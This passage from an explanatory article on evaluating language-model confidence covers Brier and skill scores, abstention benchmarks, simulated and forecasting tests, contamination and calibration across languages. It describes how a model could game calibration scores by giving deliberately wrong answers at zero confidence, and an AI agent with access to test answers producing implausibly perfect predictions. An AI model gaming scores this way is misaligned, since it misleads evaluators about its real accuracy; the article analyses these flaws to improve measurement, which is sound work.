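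The comparison is harder still when accuracy differs. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.05. That beats the honest model's 0.15, although the honest model is calibrated and its confidence is a good guide to which of its answers are right. The 95% model scores better because its uncertainty term is only 0.0475. ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, so its ranking also reflects how many questions each model can answer.

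Publishing the three terms separately solves part of this problem. Testers can also have every model rate the same stored answers, which makes the uncertainty term identical for all of them. But models tend to be more confident in their own answers than in answers from other sources, so the test no longer measures the confidence users would see.

Informative confidence takes a model's score below the uncertainty term, so irreducible uncertainty sets the limit on what a model can achieve. Dai and colleagues can calculate this limit only because they know the exact probabilities in their simulated cases.

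### Skill scores and their baselines

A skill score expresses the result as an improvement over a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that scores the same as the reference has a skill of 0. The usual reference is a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy, which makes skill equal to (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The three reports above have skills of 0.375, 0.33 and 0, and the ten-answer example has a skill of about −0.03.

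Skill scores make models with different accuracy more comparable, though not fully. A model that is right 98% of the time and states 90% confidence on every question has a skill of −0.33. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 52% has the same eight-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but its skill is only −0.03. Skill scores are unreliable on very easy or very hard question sets because the uncertainty term is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

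ConfidenceBench compares every model with 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time. A model that is right half the time and states 50% on every answer is just as well calibrated and twice as accurate, but it gets a worse score, 0.25. Any model with constant, calibrated confidence scores worse than the guesser if its accuracy is between 25% and 75%. A score above 0.1875 is therefore not evidence that a model's confidence is worse than random. A fairer reference is the score each model would get if it stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer.

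For yes/no questions about events, the natural reference forecast is the share of events that happened. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses this reference for 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, of which 40% resolved as "yes". Forecasting 40% for every question gives a reference score of 0.24. Only one of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had positive skill (0.057), and GPT-5.2 had the lowest (−0.80). Nel concludes that most of the models did worse than uninformed guessing.

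The negative figures are suspect, however, because GPT-5.2 apparently reported its confidence in its own answer. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions. If these had been probabilities of "yes", almost all its answers would have been "yes" and about 40% of them right, but 65% were right. The scoring therefore apparently treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". When GPT-5.2 stated more than 90%, its answers were right 72% of the time, but only 34% of those questions resolved as "yes". Its average confidence was 80%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points on average rather than the 40 points that its published ECE suggests. A proper score is only meaningful if the reported probability and the scored outcome refer to the same event.

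### The flaw in scoring only the chosen answer

Most tests ask for one answer and one confidence, and compute the Brier score from that pair. The score is then proper for the confidence but not for the choice of answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong.

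Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to four options. The table shows the expected result for each answer it could choose. The last column is a corrected score, explained below.

| Answer chosen | Honest confidence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected correctness minus Brier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
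| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most useful answer, A, has the worst Brier score. A model that always chooses an option it knows to be wrong and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score and an ECE of zero without answering any question correctly. This strategy is even easier in free text, where almost any nonsense is certain to be wrong.

A model is unlikely to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence in a test unless someone has trained or prompted it to improve the score. But developers do train models on such scores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier methods, which optimized only for calibration, could teach a model to answer this way. Reporting accuracy next to the Brier score would reveal the wrong answers, but a leaderboard sorted by Brier score alone would still rank the model highly.

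The first remedy is to ask for a probability for each option and add up the squared errors over all of them, as Brier did with rain and no rain. Because the model no longer chooses an answer, it cannot improve its score by choosing one it knows is wrong. With true probabilities p for the options, the expected score of an honest report is 1 − Σp², which is 0.54 for the four options above. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and one that is certain of the right option scores 0. A model that knows only that D is wrong scores 0.67, slightly better than knowing nothing, where before it could have received a perfect score.

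This is the best solution for multiple choice. The log score works the same way and equals −ln of the probability given to the correct option. Free text has no list of options, and Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer. A tester could ask for the three most likely answers with their probabilities and assign the remaining probability to "something else", but would then have to grade three answers per question.

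**Rewarding correctness.** The other remedy keeps the single answer and adds a point if it is right. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward that Damani and colleagues use is

reward = Y − (q − Y)²

For an honest report, where q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p from 0 to 1, so the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward. The average reward over a test is accuracy minus the Brier score, so anyone can calculate it from published results. Of the three invented models compared earlier, the calibrated but inaccurate one had the best Brier score, but the accurate one has the highest average reward, at 0.65 against 0.09 and −0.27 for the others.

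The same correction fails for the log score. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the log loss, an honest answer with 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Honesty gives the higher expected reward only when confidence is above about 65%. Raising the reward for correctness to five points lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward removes it, because the log loss has no upper bound. Damani and colleagues show that the correction works for bounded proper scores if the reward for correctness is large enough.

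They also tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. One version's reward was correctness alone, and the other's was correctness minus the Brier score.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: ECE |
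|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only version had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly what it would get by always claiming certainty. Asking it to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the ECE only to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. The other version kept nearly all of the accuracy and was almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA. But its Brier score there was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.235 by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. Its skill was therefore only about 0.1, and most of the improvement came from no longer always claiming certainty. Its ECE on the other datasets was 0.21, which shows that it learned the right level of confidence mainly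 for the kind of question it had trained on.

### Scoring the decision to abstain

Users often want a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving an answer it is only 20% confident in. Ordinary accuracy tests discourage abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that if wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know".

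The paper proposes to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. A tester can repeat the questions with several thresholds and check whether the model becomes suitably more selective as the threshold rises, a property the paper calls behavioral calibration.

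A single threshold provides less information about confidence than a probability does. At t = 0.5, a model gets the same score whether it considers an answer 55% or 99% likely. Averaging over all thresholds recovers the missing information. Multiplying each score by 1 − t first puts the thresholds on comparable scales, so that a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. If a model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t, its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. This is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score. Accuracy minus the Brier score therefore measures how well the model's confidence would serve users across all possible thresholds, if someone applied the thresholds correctly.

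Abstention tests also measure whether a model uses its confidence correctly when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, with its decisions to answer or abstain. Without an explicit threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the instructions set a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. A model that underweights its confidence in this way is a worse assistant, and it would lose points in an abstention test even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

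### AA-Omniscience

The best-known abstention benchmark is AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the rule is the threshold score for t = 0.5. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly.

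The index changed the ranking considerably at launch in November 2025. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%, which implies an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of the questions correctly but abstained more often, and led with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question, and so scored zero, would have come fourth.

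Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed a top score of 44 on the original version, for GPT-6 Astra. A revised version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with the old ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Even the leading model therefore usually gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

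Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that small can answer far fewer of the questions correctly, so its low rate presumably comes from declining most of them.

A weakness of the benchmark is that its instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, without stating the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose two models have identical, perfectly calibrated confidence, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One takes "confident" to mean above 50% and the other above 90%. The first gets an index of 25 and a hallucination rate of 20%, and the second an index of 9 and a hallucination rate of under 1%. These differences come from how each model interprets "confident", not from knowledge or calibration. Stating the threshold, as *Why Language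 Models Hallucinate* recommends, would remove the ambiguity.

Another defect of the hallucination rate is that extra correct answers can raise it. Suppose a model answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 120 wrong and declines 90. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 120/200, or 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) 5%. The ten extra correct answers would therefore reduce the benchmark's contribution to the model's index score from 10.04 points to 10.00. Scoring correct minus incorrect answers avoids this problem, and the model's score would rise from 67 to 68 per 100 questions.

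### What to report

No single score covers everything a user may want to know, so a benchmark should publish a small set.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with the share of questions answered | How often is the model right, and how often does it decline? |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | Is it overconfident or underconfident overall? |
| Calibration error corrected for chance, with a reliability diagram | Does each level of confidence match the share of correct answers? |
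| AUROC | Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? |
| Brier skill score, with the model's own accuracy as the reference | Is the confidence more useful than one fixed number? |
| Brier score over all options, or accuracy minus Brier score for free text | How good are the answers and the confidence together? |
| Threshold scores at 50%, 75% and 90%, with the penalty stated in the prompt | Does the model abstain when it should? |

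If a leaderboard must rank models by one number, the best choice is the Brier score over all options for multiple-choice questions, and accuracy minus the Brier score for free-text questions. With the free-text score, a refusal can count as 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so the tester does not have to invent a confidence for it. The leaderboard should not call either number "calibration", because a model can rank higher just by knowing more answers.

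## Questions with known probabilities and questions about the future

One outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. If the event happens, its true chance could have been 10% or 99%. A calibration test pools many forecasts of 70%, but it tests only whether the events' true chances average 70%. Suppose half of the events had a true chance of 90% and the other half 50%. The model would be perfectly calibrated, yet wrong by 20 percentage points on every question.

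Proper scores don't fully solve this. In the example, the model's expected Brier score is 0.21, while the true probabilities would have scored 0.17. That 0.17 is irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove using the available information. On ordinary questions nobody knows how large it is, so a tester who sees 0.21 can't tell how much of it the model could have avoided.

Three kinds of data help with different parts of the problem. In a simulation, designers can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. Questions about the future still have one outcome each, but no model can have memorized it. Repeated human judgments provide many labels for the same question.

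### Simulated cases

Dai and colleagues released ProbabilityBench in October 2026. In its peer-review setting, a model reads a short memo about an invented paper and states the probability that the paper will be accepted.

A program draws eight quality factors for the paper, such as novelty and clarity, each at level 0, 1 or 2. It multiplies each level by a weight that depends on the type of paper, and adds a small bonus for certain strong combinations. To represent variation between reviewers, it also adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, which is zero 72% of the time. The program accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious technical flaw.

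One of the published memos describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments, strong evidence and clear writing, but little novelty and a narrow topic. The paper's score is 12.0 before the random adjustment. Any negative adjustment would cause it to be rejected, and the chance of one is 14%, so the exact probability of acceptance is 86%.

The medium setting leaves novelty out of the memo. The right probability is then an average over the levels that novelty could have:

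| Hidden novelty | Chance of this level | Score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.48 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| Substantial | 0.27 | 13.7 | 0.98 |
| Major | 0.25 | 15.4 | 0.995 |

The weighted average is 0.926, which is higher than 0.86 because the reader no longer knows that the paper's novelty is low. Each probability is correct given the information in its memo. The program uses one fixed phrase for each visible fact, so the wording doesn't add or lose information. The memos also contain details, such as the number of figures, that the model has to recognize as irrelevant.

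The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the exact probability p and the model's probability q:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero if the model's probability equals the exact probability. If the model says 0.7 when the exact probability is 0.926, the divergence is 0.156. This is the part of the expected log score that a better probability would have removed, so neither irreducible uncertainty nor luck in the outcomes affects the result.

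The credit-risk setting works the same way. A company defaults if its cash and refinancing, plus a random adjustment, fall short of its obligations. One memo omits the company's cash buffer and the dates when its debts fall due. Given the rest of the memo, the exact probability of default is 12.3%. Nearly 11 of those 12.3 percentage points come from the one case where the buffer is small and most of the debt is due soon. Leaving out these two facts raises the lowest achievable error rate in this setting from 2.6% to 16.7%.

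### Sixteen models compared

Dai and colleagues tested eight generative models, which write text, and eight decision models, which return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes as examples, then judged 900 new cases per setting. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in credit risk. More expensive models did not consistently give better estimates.

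They also varied the number of examples for two cheaper models. In peer review, the decision model Jev improved from a divergence of 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna therefore did worse than a constant forecast of the overall acceptance rate, 24.1%, which ignores the memos and would have a divergence of about 0.36.

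The cause is unclear. Each example shows one outcome, so Luna may have treated lucky acceptances and unlucky rejections as evidence about the rule. But in credit risk, both models improved with more examples, and Luna's results varied considerably between repetitions.

Templated cases like these are very good for checking measurement methods, because the right answer is known, but they are a more limited test of how models handle ordinary questions. The designers chose the weights and the threshold of 11.5, and 25 examples are far too few for a model to infer them. A model's divergence therefore depends partly on whether its assumptions about peer review resemble the designers'. A model that predicted decisions at real conferences well could score badly on these cases.

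The source of uncertainty also differs. When a model answers a question about a treaty's date, the date is fixed, and the uncertainty is about whether the model has recalled it correctly. In ProbabilityBench, the model has to estimate a chance from incomplete evidence, which is closer to medical or financial forecasting. The results don't show that skill at one carries over to the other. LifeEval, the set of life-expectancy questions discussed earlier, is a useful middle case because its probabilities come from real populations.

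### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future don't rely on invented rules, because real events determine the outcomes. The 300 Kalshi questions on which only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score come from Nel's KalshiBench, a collection of 1,531 questions published in December 2025. They are a random sample of the questions that closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models. The models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, and their ECE from 0.12 to 0.40.

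Most of these calibration errors are probably too high. GPT-5.2 was apparently not the only model that gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". Three others show signs of the same misunderstanding:

| Model | Published ECE | "Yes" answers | Stated chance of "yes" above 50% | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 4.5 |
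| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 14.8 |

A model that understood the prompt should have given a probability above 50% about as often as it answered "yes", and only Claude came close to this. The last column is a safer measure because it uses the model's confidence in whichever answer it favored. It still shows overconfidence, but by 5 to 16 points instead of 12 to 40. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about five points, so Claude's overall overconfidence could be due to chance.

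Forecasting systems have improved quickly since then. ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions continuously, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them by July 2026. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. The objection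 is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and bots more directly by having them answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. In the spring round, which used 99 shared questions, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

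Both comparisons measure accuracy relative to other forecasters, so a tie with professionals does not show that events to which the bots assign a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The bots are also more than single models. The spring winner searched for news with several tools and combined the results of repeated runs, so its score is weak evidence of the confidence a user of one model would see.

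### Complications of real outcomes

ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, so a system that simply repeated the price would be about as well calibrated as the market. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined 527 entries and found that 442 scored worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. For calibration, hiding the price is simpler, though a model with web access may find it anyway.

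The training data of the Claude model tested in KalshiBench ended in April 2025, and GPT-5.2's ended in October. The models had no search tool, so Claude's information was about six months older, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. Calibration is less affected, because a model with older information can lower its confidence to match. If a benchmark is meant to compare how well models use evidence, it should give every model the same news articles, all from before the forecast.

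**Disputed resolutions.** The outcome of a real event can be recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated method of finding outcomes was wrong 1% to 5% of the time. Like wrong answer keys, such errors make an honest forecaster look overconfident. They also weaken the log score's reward for honesty. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly in each direction, a forecaster gets a better expected score by never giving a probability above 97%. Organizers who drop disputed questions should choose them without looking at the forecasts.

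Correlated events make calibration scores less reliable. Suppose 100 questions about next year's policies all depend on one election, and each resolves "yes" if one party wins and "no" if the other does. A forecaster who rightly gives each party a 50% chance will say 50% on every question and get an ECE of 0.5, whoever wins. A forecaster who gives one party a 100% chance has an even chance of a perfect score. Real questions are less strongly correlated, but even weak correlation reduces the effective sample size. If KalshiBench's 300 questions, which cover only 46 days, formed ten groups of 30 with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 122 independent questions.

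When many questions depend on one event, such as an election, the winner of a round may simply have bet most boldly and been lucky. More questions about the same election would not fix this. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters in several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that no single event dominates the results.

**Base rates.** Paleka and colleagues also argue that calibration can penalize useful forecasts. Their example is a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) but a worse ECE (about 0.01 against zero).

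This problem comes mostly from testing on a single conclave. Exactly one cardinal wins, so if the winner is a front-runner, the success rate in the 10% group must be 20%. Over many conclaves the second forecaster could be well calibrated, and the extra information would still improve the Brier score. Forecasting benchmarks should also report the share of events that happened. In KalshiBench that share was 60% for questions about companies but 21% for elections, so a model that tends to answer "no" would look better on elections for reasons unrelated to political knowledge.

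### Repeated human judgments

For questions that no future event will settle, researchers can collect answers from many people. ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published in 2020, contains 100 human judgments for each of 4,645 language problems. In most of these problems, people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 70 of 100 people choose "implies", 0.7 is the share of people who chose that answer, but not necessarily the correct probability.

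If 70 of 100 annotators chose the label "implies", whether a model should give that label a probability of 0.7 depends on the question. For "What would a randomly chosen annotator say?", 0.7 is a good target. For "Which label did most annotators choose?", the model should be almost certain of "implies", because a 70–30 split among 100 people leaves little doubt about the majority. A test that asks the second question but scores the model's probability against 0.7 will make a good model look overconfident.

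Disagreement among annotators is worth matching if it comes from the question itself. "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" may or may not imply "A musician is performing for an audience", and careful readers can disagree about it indefinitely. Disagreement is also worth matching on matters of opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive, as long as the annotators represent the people whose opinions matter.

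Disagreement among respondents is error when the question has an answer that they could look up. If 40% of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probability that it is Canberra is still 1. Carelessness also produces disagreement that is only error. Suppose all annotators would agree if they read carefully, but 10% choose one of the three labels at random. The correct label then gets about 93% of the votes, and a model that rightly states 99% looks overconfident.

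Benchmark makers can ask annotators who disagree about an item for their reasons, or give them more time or information, to see whether the disagreement persists. If the annotators come to agree, their final answer belongs in the key; otherwise, the better target is the share of annotators who chose each answer.

The number of people who judge each question also matters. If the true share is 70%, the observed share has a standard error of 4.6 points with 100 people and about 20 points with five. Dai and colleagues give an extreme case in which every question truly divides people evenly but only two people answer each one, so half of the questions look unanimous. Small panels therefore make people seem surer than they are, and a model that correctly reports 50% seems too cautious on the questions that look unanimous.

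### Memorized questions

A model that has seen test questions with their answers, usually because they were on the web, can look much better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question but gets only 60% of new questions right. If its training data included half of a 100-question test, it gets those 50 right and 30 of the others. Its accuracy is then 80%, which matches its stated confidence, so its overconfidence doesn't appear in the results. If it had stated 100% on the memorized questions and 80% on the rest, its ECE would have been 0.10, half of the 0.20 it would get on new questions.

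Partial memories can have the opposite effect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome. If a calibrated model's honest forecast is 70% for each of a set of events, and leaked information moves its forecasts halfway to the outcomes, it gives 85% to the events that happened and 35% to those that did not. Its Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.05, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.21. The model now looks underconfident, because all the events it rated 85% likely happened and none of those it rated 35% likely did.

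To test how contamination affects Brier scores, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question improved that copy's score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With the most documents per question, the score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Contamination therefore changes results most on hard questions, where one would normally expect a calibration test to find overconfidence. Zhang and Stadie did not measure calibration error directly.

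Contamination is also difficult to detect from scores. A common check compares a model's results on events before and after its training cutoff. Four of five leading models failed a version of this check even though all the questions were settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They did better on the earlier questions because their knowledge was less out of date for those events.

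A better check is to look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that has a different cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used such methods and found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models that had looked suspicious in a simple comparison showed no significant leakage, although the tests could have missed small amounts.

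### Private, new and dated questions

| Protection | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Can stay in use for years | Outsiders cannot check the answer key |
| Newly written questions | Can cover any subject | Lose their protection once published |
| Questions about future events | The answer does not exist yet | Slow, and limited to events that resolve soon |

Private questions need protection during the test as well. Testing a closed model sends the questions to its developer's servers, and repeated tests let developers tune their models to the scores even if they never see the questions. Benchmark makers can still check for memorization by drawing a public and a private set at random from the same pool. If a model is well calibrated on the public questions but overconfident on the private ones, memorization is a likely cause. Independent experts should audit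 the answer key for the private questions under a confidentiality agreement.

Newly written questions can ask about old facts, since a calibration test should include things the model has learned. The aim is only to prevent the model from recalling the test itself. Rewording an old question protects against this less well, because the model may still recognize the content. New editions also differ in difficulty, so a change in measured calibration from one year to the next may come from the questions rather than the model.

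Questions about events after a model's training cutoff are the best protection against testing it on answers it has already seen, but only if the cutoff is accurate. Developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, and the training data can include some later information. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt stated a later cutoff, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. The model's release date is a safer limit than its cutoff, and recording forecasts before the outcome is safer still.

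Testers who don't want to wait often ask models about past events as if they were still in the future. This reintroduces several kinds of leakage. A search engine restricted to pages from before December 2018 still prominently featured Wuhan's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100 and already knows the answer, that answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had this kind of flaw.

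An advantage of simulations is that their makers can generate new cases for every test. They can also use the exact probabilities to detect leaked test answers. In ProbabilityBench's credit-risk setting, Dai and colleagues let an AI agent see the test answers while it wrote a prediction program. The program predicted all 500 outcomes correctly, although the best possible forecaster would average 97.5%. Scored against the exact probabilities, the same predictions had an expected accuracy of only 96.1%, because they matched even the unlikely outcomes that happened to occur.

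## Comparing topics, languages and groups of people

A model with an overall ECE of zero can be miscalibrated for every group, as the earlier example of questions about two countries showed, or for every topic. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions about US state capitals and about citations for mathematical theorems, always with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 90% of the capitals and 50% of the citations right. Its overall accuracy of 70% matches its confidence, but it is underconfident by 20 percentage points on capitals and overconfident by 20 on citations. The two topics come from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), which argues that confidence should be calibrated for each kind of question.

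Errors can also cancel within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated the probability that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was correct, and recalibrated the estimates by topic. For new computer-security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. Of these, the answers for which the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options had an average estimate of 75.6%, but only 50.0% were correct. The other 53 answers had an average estimate of 76.4%, and 90.6% were correct. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

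### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated within a group g if

P(correct | confidence = q, group = g) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

Multicalibration requires this for every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a medical question in Tamil can count under "medicine", "Tamil" and "medicine in Tamil". For each group, the squared calibration error is

error(g) = Σ P(confidence = q | group g) × (share correct in g at q − q)²

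The sum runs over the confidence levels q. In the opening example, the error is 0.04 for each topic and 0 for both together.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. The standard applies only to groups that someone could identify from the available information before the outcomes are known. Without that limit, "questions the model will get wrong" would count as a group, and only a model with perfect foresight could be calibrated on it.

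In practice, researchers allow some error. Detommaso and colleagues call a model approximately multicalibrated if error(g) is below α divided by the group's share of all questions, where α is a small number chosen in advance. This allows larger errors in smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be up to about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the questions, and up to about 22 for one that makes up 2%. The rule makes sense when data are scarce, but a benchmark meant to protect small groups should collect more questions from them and apply the same limit to all groups.

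A simpler measure is the group's confidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy), which needs far fewer questions.

### Data for a fair comparison

What counts as a fair comparison depends on how the groups are defined.

| Groups defined by | Suitable data | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | Random samples from each subject, with results by difficulty | Difficulty and the quality of the answer keys |
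| Language or dialect of the person asking | The same questions, translated or rewritten by native speakers | Quality of the translation, and whether speakers would ask such questions |
| People the question is about | The same case with one attribute changed | Whether the attribute changes the right answer |

Topics are the hardest to compare because a chemistry question has no equivalent in tax law. A difference in calibration between topics may also have little to do with their content. Fedorova and colleagues corrected confidence using only features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Calibration across topics improved on all four of their question sets, even though the correction did not use the topics. Two topics can therefore differ in calibration just because one leads to uncertain reasoning more often.

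### Measurements across languages

The most detailed recent comparison is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each option, on matching questions in 14 languages. For each model, the study also found the confidence threshold above which its English answers were 95% accurate, and applied that threshold unchanged to the other languages. The table shows averages over the models.

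| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6 |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, so the models became more overconfident. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3, but on reasoning questions both fell by 1.4. A company that set its threshold in English would unknowingly accept twice as many errors in Tamil, 10% instead of 5%. The test used at most 100 questions per benchmark and language, so results for one task in one language are much less certain than the averages.

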